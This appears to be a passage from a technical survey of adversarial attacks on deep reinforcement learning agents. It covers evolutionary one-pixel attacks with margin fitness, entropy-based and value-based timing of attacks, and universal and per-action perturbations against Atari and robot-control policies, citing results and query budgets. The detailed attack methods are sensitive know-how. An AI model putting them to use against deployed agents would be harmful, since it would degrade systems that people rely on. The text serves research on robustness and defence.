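One obvious choice of fitness is the distance between the action probabilities before and after the perturbation, but a large shift can leave the same action on top. Qu and colleagues maximise the margin instead:

F(δ) = max_{e≠o} π(e | s + δ) − π(o | s + δ)

Here s is the clean observation, o is the action the policy chooses on it, and e is any other action. The margin lies between −1 and 1.

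Suppose a policy assigns its four actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01. The table compares three invented candidates on three possible fitness measures.

| Candidate | Action probabilities | L2 distance from clean output | Probability of original action | Margin | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50, 0.45, 0.04, 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.05 | first |
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.90 | −0.85 | first |
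| B | 0.46, 0.49, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.46 | +0.03 | second |
| C | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 | first |

Only B changes the action, and it ranks first by margin. A search that rewarded L2 distance would select A, which moves the output ten times as far as B but increases the original action's lead over its nearest rival. A search that tried to lower the original action's probability would select C, which leaves that lead unchanged.

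Qu and colleagues state as a theorem that if the margin is positive, a policy that always takes its most probable action must change its action. A positive margin means that some action e has a higher probability than o, so o is no longer the most probable. The converse also holds, apart from ties, because a negative margin means that o has a higher probability than every other action and the policy still chooses it. The attacker can therefore tell from the sign of the margin whether the attack has worked, and can stop searching once a candidate has a positive margin.

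The theorem does not apply to a policy that samples its actions. Under sampling, candidate B lowers the chance of the first action from 50% to 46%, while candidate A raises it to 90%. If the first action is the better one, candidate A would improve the agent's play.

Attacks on other control tasks sometimes maximise a distance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, as the loss in some of the attacks it compares. This makes more sense when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, because a larger shift in the output usually means a larger change in movement. In the four-action example, the divergence from the clean output is about 0.69 for A and 0.003 for B, so maximising it would favour A even more strongly than maximising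 L2 does.

### Encoding a pixel

Qu and colleagues use a sparse encoding that stores three numbers, (x, y, value), for each changed pixel. The value is how much the pixel's grey level changes.

The encoding contains no number for choosing among the four stacked images, and Qu and colleagues do not state whether a candidate changes the pixel in one image or in all four. Their abstract describes the smallest attack on Breakout as a change to 0.01% of the input. This fits a change at the same position in all four images, because four of the stack's 28,224 values are 0.014%. It also fits a change in one image if they counted only that image's 7,056 pixels, of which one is again 0.014%. Measured against the whole stack, a change in one image would be only 0.0035%.

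The two versions can affect the network differently. The first convolutional layer gives each of the four images its own weights, w₁ to w₄. If the attacker adds v to a pixel in all four images, the output of a filter covering that pixel shifts by v(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄). If only the newest image changes, the shift is vw₄. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the four-image change has two and a half times the effect. A filter that detects movement might instead have weights of 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.5. The four-image change would then have no effect on the filter's output, while changing only the newest image would shift it by 0.5v.

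Changing all four images also requires a more powerful attacker. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that by the time the attacker has computed a perturbation, the agent may already have clean copies of the earlier images in its memory, which the attacker would have to overwrite. They rule this out in their own attacks because anyone who could rewrite the agent's memory wouldn't need carefully computed perturbations.

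An attacker who changes only the newest image, before it enters the stack, avoids this problem but loses some control. Each image stays in the stack for four decisions, so six altered images could affect as many as 24 observations. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to establish whether the attack changes pixels before or after the images are stacked, because this affects the strength of a "one-pixel" attack and the number of decisions it influences.

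### The search on one observation

For each observation, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker reads the policy's probabilities on the clean observation and notes the preferred action o.
2. If the entropy rule marks the observation as unimportant, the attacker leaves it alone.
3. Otherwise, the attacker creates a population of ten candidates, either at random or with the help of an earlier solution.
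4. The attacker runs the usual loop of querying, scoring, selecting and varying, with the margin as fitness, a selection rate of 0.2 and a mutation rate of 0.1.
5. As soon as a candidate has a positive margin, the search stops and the agent receives that perturbed observation. Otherwise the search ends after 400 evaluations.

With ten candidates per population, a selection rate of 0.2 leaves two parents, and 400 evaluations allow 40 populations. If the search fails, sending the best candidate anyway doesn't help the attacker, because its negative margin means the policy would still choose the same action.

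A search of 400 queries is small by the standards of image classification. The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues used at least 12,400 on average, 31 times as many. Random search might also succeed within 400 queries if enough pixel changes work. If 1% of all possible one-pixel changes flip the action on an observation, 400 random tries have a 98% chance of finding at least one. The chance drops to 33% if only 0.1% work, and to 4% if 0.01% work. Selection and crossover can therefore make much difference only on observations where successful changes are rare.

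Crossover is also less useful with one pixel than with several. For example, the one-pixel parents (40, 20, 200) and (50, 30, 250) can produce the child (40, 30, 250), which takes its first number from the first parent and the other two from the second. This child changes a pixel in a position that neither parent tested, so the parents' success is little guide to whether it will work. With two pixels, a child can take one complete pixel from each parent. If each pixel had moved the policy part of the way towards another action, the combination may be enough to change the action.

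Hou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, reuse the attack as a test problem for evolutionary algorithms. In their version, the attack changes four pixels, encoded as twelve numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number mutates with a probability of 0.1, so on average 1.2 of a child's twelve numbers change. Mutation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a coordinate, that is 42 pixels, or half the width of the screen, so a mutation usually moves the pixel far across the screen.

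Margin fitness can also lose information when the policy is almost certain of its action. If the original action has a probability of 0.999999999, single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. Suppose one candidate raises the probability of the best alternative from one in a billion to two in a billion, and another raises it to five in a billion. Both score −1, although the second is a better starting point. Comparing logarithms of probabilities, as GenAttack does, would preserve the difference. This matters for Qu and colleagues' attack because their timing rule picks observations on which the policy is confident.

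### Choosing moments by entropy

The timing rule uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one action, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. Low entropy means that the policy strongly prefers one action, and Qu and colleagues treat such observations as the important ones. The attacker attacks only when the entropy is below a chosen threshold.

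If the policy gives its four actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01 on one observation, the entropy is 0.88 nats, or 64% of the maximum for four actions. If the probabilities on a second observation are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 nats, or 12% of the maximum. With a threshold of 30%, the attacker would skip the first observation and attack the second. The attacker needs no extra information to compute the entropy, since the policy's output on the clean observation already contains the probabilities.

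The reasoning is that a policy strongly favors one action when the choice matters. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. Several moves may work equally well while the ball is high and moving away, but only one may save it when it is about to pass the paddle.

*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) supplies a formal link between preference and importance. It proves that, when a policy that chooses actions by probability is optimal, its probabilities follow a softmax of the action values. With τ for the scale of that softmax, the relation gives

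Q(s, o) − Q(s, e) = τ log [π(o | s) / π(e | s)].

Switching from the best action to the runner-up lowers expected reward by τ log(0.50/0.45), or 0.11τ, in the first of the two observations above and by τ log(0.97/0.01), or 4.6τ, in the second. If τ is the same in both, the loss is about 43 times as large for the second, low-entropy observation.

The relation is only a rough guide for real agents. Trained policies are not optimal, and τ may vary between situations. A policy can also become nearly certain about a choice between two equally good actions because training happened to reinforce one more often. In that case, low entropy does not mean that the choice affects the score.

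For DQN, entropy depends on how the attacker converts Q-values into probabilities. With a plain softmax, τ is 1 and the relation holds exactly for the network's own estimates, whether or not they are accurate. Low entropy then means the network estimates large differences in value between actions. But entropy also depends on the scale of the Q-values. For Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.5, multiplying by ten lowers the entropy from 98% of the maximum to 56%. One entropy threshold may therefore select very different shares of observations from a DQN agent and a PPO agent, or from DQN agents playing different games.

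The rule also makes each search harder. A low-entropy observation starts with a margin close to −1, so a perturbation must shift the output much further to change the action. In the two examples, the starting margin is −0.05 for the high-entropy observation and −0.96 for the low-entropy one. An attacker who wants many action flips for few queries would choose high-entropy observations, while one who wants the most damage per flip would choose low-entropy ones.

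### Results on six games

Qu and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR to play six Atari games. ACKTR is a relative of A2C that approximates the loss function's curvature to choose better training steps. They repeated their tests over 30 runs and measured the return, so their results show the harm to the agent's score as well as changes in its actions.

On Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked observation reduced the return by more than half for all four policies. The attacker runs a new search each time, so the altered pixel can be in a different place at every decision, and a single episode may involve hundreds of different pixels.

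DQN did worse on Qbert, where changing two pixels cut its return from about 10,000 to 0. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and scores 25 points for each cube that takes on the target colour, so a return of 0 means the agent did not make a single scoring hop.

The timing experiments show that an attacker can also leave most observations untouched. Qu and colleagues reduced DQN's return on Breakout from 224 to 13.7, a loss of 94%, by attacking about six frames. Their abstract gives the share of attacked frames as 1%, which implies an episode of about 600 decisions, or 40 seconds of play. At 400 evaluations per attacked frame, the searches would need at most 2,400 queries for the whole episode, compared with up to 240,000 if all 600 decisions were attacked.

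The Breakout result is plausible because a player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle. Six wrong moves could end a game if most of them came just as the ball arrived. On a deterministic emulator, an agent may also have learned to repeat one successful sequence of moves, and it may play badly once a single changed action takes it into unfamiliar positions. Tests with sticky actions would help separate the two effects, because the agent would have had to cope with disturbances before the attack.

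The 30 runs reduce the influence of luck in the genetic search and during play, but they do not show how much vulnerability varies among networks trained by the same method from different starting weights. Huang and colleagues better accounted for this variation by testing up to three policies for each game and method, but they used gradients to choose pixels. Qu and colleagues showed that an attacker can find damaging pixels just by querying the victim policy.

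### From a changed action to a lower score

Qu and colleagues base their claim that any departure from the best action lowers the total reward on Bellman's principle of optimality. The principle concerns the best possible policy, whose action values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max_{a′} Q*(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q* in every state.

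The claim fails when two actions are equally good, because they have the same Q* and an attack that swaps one for the other does not lower the expected return. The principle guarantees only that the new action is no better than the old one.

The claim can also fail because the victim policy is not optimal. For a policy π, let V^π(s) be the expected future return from state s if π plays on without interference. Let Q^π(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a once and then follows π. Without discounting, the total effect of an attack is

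attacked return − normal return = E[Σₜ (Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ))],

where the average is over the states the agent visits under attack. When the attack leaves a deterministic policy's action unchanged, Q^π equals V^π and the term is zero. Only flipped actions contribute, and each contributes the difference between the new action's value and the value of what the policy would have done.

A flip's contribution can be positive, negative or zero. Suppose the agent would normally move right, for an expected 40 more points, but the attack makes it move left. If moving left also leads to 40 points, the flip contributes 0. If it lets the ball past and leads to 33, the flip contributes −7. If moving right was a mistake and moving left leads to 42, the flip contributes +2 and the attack helps the agent. The third case is possible only when the policy isn't optimal, and a trained network's policy may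 not be.

The action flip rate can therefore be a poor guide to the loss of return. An attack that flips 200 harmless choices may reduce return less than one that flips six important ones. Margin fitness adds to this problem because it accepts whichever alternative action is easiest to reach. On an uncertain observation, that is usually the policy's second choice, which may be almost as good as the first. The entropy rule partly compensates by avoiding such observations.

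*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* draws a similar contrast between attacks on policies and attacks on classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. Attacks that only lower the probability of a policy's preferred action apply the same goal to reinforcement learning, even though some wrong actions are much worse than others. The paper also discusses an earlier attack that pushes the policy towards the action with the lowest estimated value, but the attacker needs the action values to do this.

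An evolutionary attacker with access to a DQN's Q-values could use the same idea by finding the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean observation and evolving a perturbation that makes the agent prefer it. Each success should do more damage if the network's estimates are accurate, but it would be harder to achieve because the attacker could no longer settle for whichever other action is easiest to induce.

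An attacker can also be trained to lower the victim's return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* does this with PPO, so the adversary can learn to make a change that does no immediate harm but leads to a larger loss later. The paper compares attacks by average reward over 50 episodes and treats the attack with the lowest reward as the strongest. Its experiments cover continuous control tasks, not Atari games, and its adversary needs a training phase that the genetic attack does not.

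The returns that Qu and colleagues measured still stand, because the score fell from 224 to 13.7 whether or not Bellman's principle guarantees a loss. The objections apply to the general claim that an action flip is enough, and to studies that report only flips. It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the timing. An experimenter could test this by forcing random actions at the same six moments without changing any pixels. If the return fell just as far, the agent's lack of tolerance for brief mistakes would explain most of the loss.

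### Warm starts and later use of the attack

A random start uses ten random initial candidates, while a warm start replaces one of them with a perturbation that succeeded on an earlier observation. If that perturbation works again, the attacker needs only one query. If it fails but comes close, it can still serve as a parent. Including it displaces only one random candidate.

A follow-up from the same group, *Frame-Correlation Transfers Trigger Economical Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), develops this into three methods for carrying information between frames. The simplest reuses an earlier solution. The other two use random projections and principal components, which are standard ways of shortening long lists of numbers, such as images. Tests again covered four trained policies and six Atari games. The methods often cut the time needed to compute an attack to nearly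 zero, although the more elaborate ones require more computation.

Hou and colleagues tested what happens when most earlier solutions are unhelpful. They attacked ACKTR agents on BeamRider, Qbert and Seaquest, using the same margin fitness and a population of ten but allowing up to 1,000 evaluations per search. For each game, they chose a target frame and collected 1,000 other frames with solved attacks. They counted a frame as related to the target if at least 60% of the candidates in its final population shortened the search when transferred. They then tested with the share of related frames set to 24%, 14% and 4%.

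As the share fell, the algorithms generally needed more generations to change the agent's action. Two methods, sTrEO and AMTEA, did best in all three games. Both build probability models of earlier solutions and adjust how much they draw on each model during the search. They needed fewer generations than a plain genetic algorithm or one that inserted old solutions at the start, but they took longer to complete 1,000 evaluations. An attacker limited mainly by the number of queries would favour them, while one with little computing time might do better with the simpler methods.

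In one successful flip, from the shooting game BeamRider, an enemy is directly in front of the agent's ship. The agent normally fires and scores, but after the attack changes a few pixels, it moves sideways instead. Hou and colleagues interpret the altered pixels as a false bullet that the agent tries to avoid. This flip clearly hurts the agent, which loses a chance to score.

Hou and colleagues come closest to replicating the original attack, but two of them, Abhishek Gupta and Yew-Soon Ong, also worked on *Minimalistic Attacks*. They confirm that a genetic algorithm can flip the actions of ACKTR agents by changing four pixels. They measure success by the number of generations before the margin first exceeds zero, and do not measure how much the agents' scores fall. No independent group appears to have repeated the tests of lost return on Breakout and Qbert.

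## Attacking a whole episode: which frames to change and when one perturbation serves many

The genetic attack treats each observation as a separate problem and stops as soon as the agent's action changes, regardless of how that affects the rest of the game. To minimize the agent's return, an attacker has to judge perturbations by their combined effect over hundreds of decisions.

### Using the return as fitness

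Suppose a Pong agent has its paddle in the right place and an attack makes it move the paddle one step up. This change alone is harmless, because the agent moves back at its next decision. If the attacker also changes the next four decisions, the paddle may end up too far away to return the ball. The first change is useful only because of the later ones, so a search confined to one observation would not measure its value.

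Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, express this dependence in a formula. Let χ be the attacker's rule for altering observations. The agent under attack then follows the combined policy π∘χ, which alters the observation and then chooses an action. For a deterministic policy, the value to the attacker of showing the agent s̄ when the true state is s is

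Q_attack(s, s̄) = −Q^{π∘χ}(s, π(s̄)).

Two perturbations that lead to the same action are equally good for the attacker, and the value of that action depends on how the agent will play while the attack continues. Gradient attacks instead rely on the unattacked agent's probabilities or Q-values, so Russo and Proutiere call them a first-order approximation of the best attack.

Russo and Proutiere searched for χ with reinforcement learning, giving the attacker the negative of the agent's reward. They tested it on MountainCar, a simple control task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill and the agent loses a point per time step. The agent averaged −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack and −163 under the trained attack. They also attacked DQN agents playing Pong. They described the screen by four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle, and let the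 attacker shift one of them by a single pixel. After the attacker had trained for 500 episodes, the agent's score was close to the lowest possible. The attacker needed the true game state, the agent's actions and the rewards, but not the network's weights or probabilities.

Considering future reward seems to matter more than coordinating one perturbation with the next. He et al. built an attack that conditions each perturbation on earlier ones, but it did only about 3% better than attacks that already used future rewards.

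An evolutionary search can pursue the same goal by using the negative of the return as its fitness, but each evaluation then takes many more queries. The Breakout episode that Qu and colleagues attacked lasted about 600 decisions, so testing one candidate on it takes about 600 queries. With 240,000 queries, an attacker can run about 400 whole-episode evaluations, or about 400 evaluations at each decision. The whole-episode search also requires restarting the game for each evaluation, which Tekgul and colleagues assume an attacker facing a live agent cannot do.

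The return is also noisy if the game or the agent's choices are partly random. Suppose episode returns have a standard deviation of 60 points, and candidate A lowers the average return by 20 points more than candidate B. If the attacker plays one episode with each, B will look better about 41% of the time. With 25 episodes each, the attacker will still pick the wrong candidate about 12% of the time. A genetic algorithm that copies its best candidate unchanged may keep a lucky one for many generations unless the attacker tests it again. Turning off the randomness removes the noise, but the search may then find an attack that works only on one exact sequence of play.

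Assigning credit is even harder. A plan that changes one pixel at each of 600 decisions contains 1,800 numbers, but the attacker gets back a single score and cannot tell which changes lowered it. Altering an early change also leads the agent to different screens, where the later changes may no longer work. On a deterministic emulator, all candidates that don't change any of the agent's actions get the same return, so selection has no basis for choosing among them.

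Evolving an attack on a whole episode is therefore practical only if a few numbers can describe the attack. An attacker can keep the numbers few by evolving a rule for when to attack, or by reusing one perturbation on many frames.

### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

An attacker who can choose whether to attack at each of L decisions has 2^L possible schedules. For 600 decisions, the number of schedules has 181 digits. Even if the attacker alters exactly six of the 600 observations, there are about 63 trillion ways to choose them.

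Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid this search with a simple rule. They calculate the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions,

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s),

and attack whenever c(s) is at least a threshold β. For DQN, they first convert the Q-values with a softmax. Like the entropy rule, this treats a strong preference as a sign that the choice matters. In the paper's Pong example, the agent strongly prefers to move up as the ball arrives, but a perturbation makes it move down and miss.

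Lin and colleagues tested this strategically timed attack on DQN and A3C agents in five games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. Qu and colleagues attacked only about 1% of frames on Breakout with their entropy rule, but the games, perturbations and standards of success differ, so these results do not establish which rule is better.

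The timing rule needs only the action probabilities on the clean observation, so it works with score-based access, but Lin and colleagues used a gradient-based optimiser to compute the perturbations. They aimed for the agent's least preferred action, which suits the rule because c(s) is the gap in probability between the most and least preferred actions. The rule suits margin fitness less well, because margin fitness accepts any other action. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, c(s) is 0.49, but the easiest change is to an action that the agent considers almost as good. An evolutionary attacker who uses this rule should either evolve perturbations towards the least preferred action or measure the gap between the top two actions instead.

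### Attacking when a reward is near

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, chose which frames to attack using the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong with FGSM, and altered a frame only if its estimated value was above 1.4. They reasoned that an attack does most damage just before the agent would earn a reward.

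The comparison attack altered every tenth frame regardless of what was happening. It made about 125 changes per episode and did little harm. The value-guided attack made about 120 changes and was much more effective. Both attacks used the same kind of perturbation about equally often, so the difference comes from the timing. Kos and Song show this for one game and one training method, using learning curves without a summary number.

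A high value means that a reward is likely, but the next action may not matter. In Pong, for example, once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does. The preference gap should be small then, so a rule that requires both a high value and a large gap might waste fewer attacks. An attacker who sees only an A3C agent's action probabilities cannot use the value rule, because the value estimate comes from the critic. In a DQN agent, the highest Q-value estimates the same quantity.

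### Looking several steps ahead

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the preference gap measures only the effect of one step, not what follows. Their critical point attack uses a trained network to predict the next screen from the current screen and an action. At each step, the attacker lists every sequence of wrong actions over the next N steps and predicts the state of the game a little later. The attacker then compares this with the state predicted under normal play, and attacks if the difference exceeds a threshold. With six actions and N = 2, there are only 36 sequences to compare.

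The attack needed two altered steps on Pong and Breakout. This is hard to compare with the 25% in Lin and colleagues' tests, because that figure refers to the return of a whole game. A game of Pong runs to 21 points, and two wrong moves in a row would normally lose the agent one point. The attack also needs a hand-written measure of damage for each task, such as a car's distance from the centre of the road in a driving game. Sun and colleagues tried using the reward instead, but reward predictions became inaccurate over longer horizons. They also trained a second attacker, the antagonist, which learns from the agent's reward when to attack and which action to induce. It needed no such measure and succeeded in fewer than five steps on four simulated robot tasks.

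A prediction model also makes population-based search cheaper, because the attacker can test candidates without playing the game. Lin and colleagues did this in what they call the enchanting attack, which steers the agent towards a chosen game state. The candidates are sequences of actions, not pixel changes. The search runs as follows:

1. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and uses a video-prediction model to estimate the screen each would lead to.
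2. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences whose final screens are closest to the target.
3. The attacker adjusts the sampling probabilities to favour the actions in those sequences, and repeats the process for several rounds.
4. The attacker perturbs the current observation to induce the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state.

The agent ended up close enough to the target in more than 70% of trials on three of the five games when the target was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were random states, so these figures measure control over the agent rather than lost return.

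### Evolved timing

In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary method to learn when to attack. They tested it on three robot control and navigation tasks, not on Atari games: moving a robot arm to a target, collecting yellow bananas while avoiding blue ones, and driving a simulated toy car called Donkey Car.

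Their black-box method uses parameter-exploring policy gradients, a close relative of NES, to train a controller that decides when to disturb the agent's observations. Each sample is a complete set of controller parameters, and its fitness is the attacker's total reward when that controller times the attack. The search requires only observed states and rewards, and it assigns credit to the whole timing rule rather than to each decision.

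Yang and colleagues also developed an online-learning method that keeps a weight for each action, updates the weights from the Q-values at every step, and attacks when a weighted version of the preference gap exceeds a threshold. They call this a white-box method, although its timing rule uses only Q-values. The table gives average returns for DQN agents, where "preference gap" refers to Lin and colleagues' rule.

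| Task | No attack | Random timing | Preference gap | Evolved timing | Online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Banana collector | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Donkey Car | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Evolved timing was far better than random timing and about as good as timing based on the preference gap, which requires the agent's action values or probabilities. The results for A3C agents were similar. Evolution found reasonable moments to attack from rewards alone, but an attacker who can read the action values or probabilities would gain little from it.

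These returns average over three kinds of disturbance: replacing the observation with zeros, applying a Gaussian filter and adding an FGSM perturbation. Replacing the observation with zeros is not a small change, so the returns do not measure a small-perturbation attack. FGSM also requires gradients. Yang and colleagues define the attacker's reward oddly, as the negative absolute value of the agent's reward. If the controller receives this at each step, the attacker is penalized as much for making the agent collect a harmful blue banana as for letting it collect a yellow one. The plain negative of the agent's reward might have produced a stronger attack.

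### Reusing one perturbation

Timing rules reduce the number of observations to attack, but the attacker still has to compute a perturbation for each one. Kos and Song's results on Pong suggest that this may be unnecessary. They computed an FGSM perturbation on every tenth frame and reused it on the nine frames in between, which was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. Leaving those nine frames clean made the attack much weaker. Unlike a warm start, this reuse requires no new search.

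A universal perturbation extends this reuse to a whole game and to later games. The attacker looks for a single δ that solves

max E_{o∼D}[L(δ; o)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where D is a set of recorded observations and L measures how far δ changes the policy's output on observation o. The attacker does all the computation in advance and then adds the same δ to every observation. Attackers usually find δ with gradients. The universal baseline in *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that plan with a learned model of the world, still works this way.

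Tekgul and colleagues prepared universal perturbations for DQN, PPO and A2C agents playing Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Their attacker copies the victim policy's weights and records one episode. In the main version, UAP-S, the attacker keeps only the observations on which the agent's preferences are stronger than average and goes through them one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails to change the agent's action, the attacker uses gradients to find the smallest addition that would, adds it to δ and reapplies the cap. The attacker stops when δ changes the action on 95% of the observations or after a set number of iterations.

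UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four stacked images, and a second version, UAP-O, uses the same pattern on all four. With an L∞ cap of 0.004, about one grey level, UAP-S cut the return by more than half for every agent and game. At 0.01, it reduced the DQN agent's score on Pong from 21 to −21, the lowest possible, and UAP-O reduced it to −19.8. On Freeway, the return fell from 34 to 2.1 with UAP-S and to 4.0 with UAP-O. Random noise of the same size did little harm, so the exact pattern matters.

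For the Pong DQN agent, UAP-S took 36 seconds to prepare the perturbation and UAP-O took 138 seconds. Adding it during play took 0.027 milliseconds of the roughly 16 milliseconds available between screens. The attacker adds the pattern to each image as it arrives, so they don't need to overwrite images the agent has already stored. Tekgul and colleagues point out that attacks that estimate gradients from repeated queries are too slow for this setting. Running a new genetic search at every decision is also too slow.

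Atari games may be unusually easy targets for universal perturbations, because the screens in one game look alike and episodes tend to follow similar paths. A simpler method in the same paper averages the gradients from the first observations of an episode. It was about as effective as UAP-O on Atari agents. However, it fooled an ImageNet classifier on at most 30% of images, compared with 78% for the more elaborate method UAP-S is based on.

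Some defences did worse against universal perturbations than against FGSM. Visual Foresight predicts the current image from earlier ones and overrides the agent's action when the two don't match. On Pong, with perturbations capped at 0.01, it restored the score to the full 21 against FGSM but only to 0.7 against UAP-S. An agent trained to resist perturbations kept its score of 21 at that cap but fell to about −20.6 against UAP-S at 0.02. Tekgul and colleagues propose detecting attacks from the agent's behaviour, since an agent under attack chooses unusual sequences of actions for it.

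### One perturbation for each action

UAP-S changes the agent's action but leaves open which action replaces it. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, give the attacker that choice by preparing one perturbation, or mask, for each action. The mask δₐ should make the agent choose action a whatever is on the screen. For each a, the attacker maximises

E_{o∼D}[log π(a | o + δₐ, earlier images)] − α‖δₐ‖₂, subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε,

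where α controls how strongly the search favours small masks. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would favour large ones.) Preparation takes 10,000 recorded observations and read access to the victim's weights. During play, a separate target policy selects the action the attacker wants, and the attacker adds the matching mask to the newest image only.

Hussenot and colleagues tested whether the masks could make a DQN agent play like Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. They used Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid with sticky actions on, and averaged over five victim agents with 80 runs each. With suitable settings, the masks made the agent take the intended action more than 99% of the time, and its return rose to Rainbow's level. Successful attacks usually lower the return, but here the rise shows that the attacker controlled the agent's play. At a weaker setting, the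 agent took the intended action 85% of the time, which was not enough for its return to reach Rainbow's.

The masks also simplify the search over a whole episode. An attacker who has one for every action chooses among at most 18 actions at each decision, instead of among 28,224 input values. The attacker could train or evolve a target policy that plays as badly as possible, with the return as its fitness, and use the masks to impose it on the victim. Hussenot and colleagues note that the target policy could minimise the agent's reward, but they did not test such a policy.

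White-box CopyCAT and the attacks by Tekgul and colleagues both need the victim's weights. An attacker without them can compute perturbations on an imitation of the victim. Most black-box versions of gradient attacks do this, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). In a preliminary black-box test on Air Raid, Hussenot and colleagues trained masks on four other DQN agents. They made 100 masks per action from different random starts, queried the victim with each, and kept the one that most often produced the intended action. The selected masks worked, though less well than those made with the victim's weights.

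This selection step resembles one generation of an evolutionary search, with a population of 100 and a fitness score but no mutation or crossover. An attacker could continue the search by varying the best masks and querying the victim again.

### Evolving a universal perturbation

The clearest recent account of evolving a universal perturbation comes from image classification. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm with 50 candidates. Each candidate contains one decimal number for every pixel and colour channel, and most of these start at zero. Its fitness is

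fitness = Γ(Δ) − λ · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − ε),

where Γ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong with perturbation Δ added. The second term penalises candidates whose size exceeds ε, and λ sets how heavily. Over 64 generations, the algorithm lowers ε from 85 to 35, so candidates can start large but must shrink.

Each generation proceeds as follows:

1. The algorithm adds every candidate to a batch of 64 images and queries the classifier.
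2. It picks parents by tournament: it draws a few candidates at random and takes the fittest.
3. It creates children by taking each number from one parent or the other with equal probability.
4. It selects some of the children and replaces about 0.5% of their numbers with new random values.
5. If the perturbations are still too large, it sets some numbers back to zero.

Wang and colleagues at first kept the best candidate unchanged in each generation, as GenAttack does. A large random perturbation from the first generation then remained the best throughout the search, because its smaller descendants fooled the agent on fewer images, so they dropped the rule. They also tried using new images in every generation, but a candidate that did well on one batch often failed on the next. Changing the batch every four generations gave the search time to improve without fitting the perturbation to 64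 particular images.

The final perturbation reduced the accuracy of GoogLeNet, the network used in the search, from 69.8% to 40.6%. Without further queries, it also reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 81.1% to 58.2%. Evolution seems to have shrunk the perturbation more than it strengthened it. Between the first and last generations, the perturbation's L2 norm fell from about 110 to 40, while the share of misclassified images in the batch rose from 51.6% to 54.7%, a difference of two images out of 64, measured on different batches. Comparing the result with random noise of the same size would show how much of the accuracy loss depends on the evolved pattern.

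No one appears to have published an evolved universal perturbation against an Atari agent, but the method would need few changes. The attacker would record observations from several episodes and use the share of flipped actions as Γ. With the same settings, the search would take 50 × 64 × 64 = 204,800 queries, close to the 240,000 needed to run the genetic attack at every decision of one 600-decision episode. However, the attacker would run the search only once and could then attack later episodes without any queries.

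Testing on a batch also helps an attacker with action-only access. Across 64 observations, a candidate can flip from 0 to 64 actions, and selection can use that count to rank candidates more finely than a single yes-or-no result would allow. An attacker with score-based access could use the average margin instead, which also rewards perturbations that bring the policy closer to a flip.

An attacker could use the flip rate for most of the search, but because it is a poor guide to lost return, the few best candidates should then be tested in full episodes. Recorded observations are also limited because they come from normal play, and an agent under attack soon reaches screens that are not in the recording. CopyCAT's masks kept working on such screens, but they were computed using gradients and 10,000 observations. Whether a genetic algorithm can find equally robust perturbations from a few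 small batches is untested.

### Searching for game states in which the agent fails

Software testers also use evolutionary search against game-playing agents, an approach called search-based testing, but they usually change the game's starting conditions instead of the agent's observations. The agent sees the true state of the game, and testers search for situations it handles badly. An adversarial attack changes the agent's input, so the agent can fail even in a state it would normally handle well.

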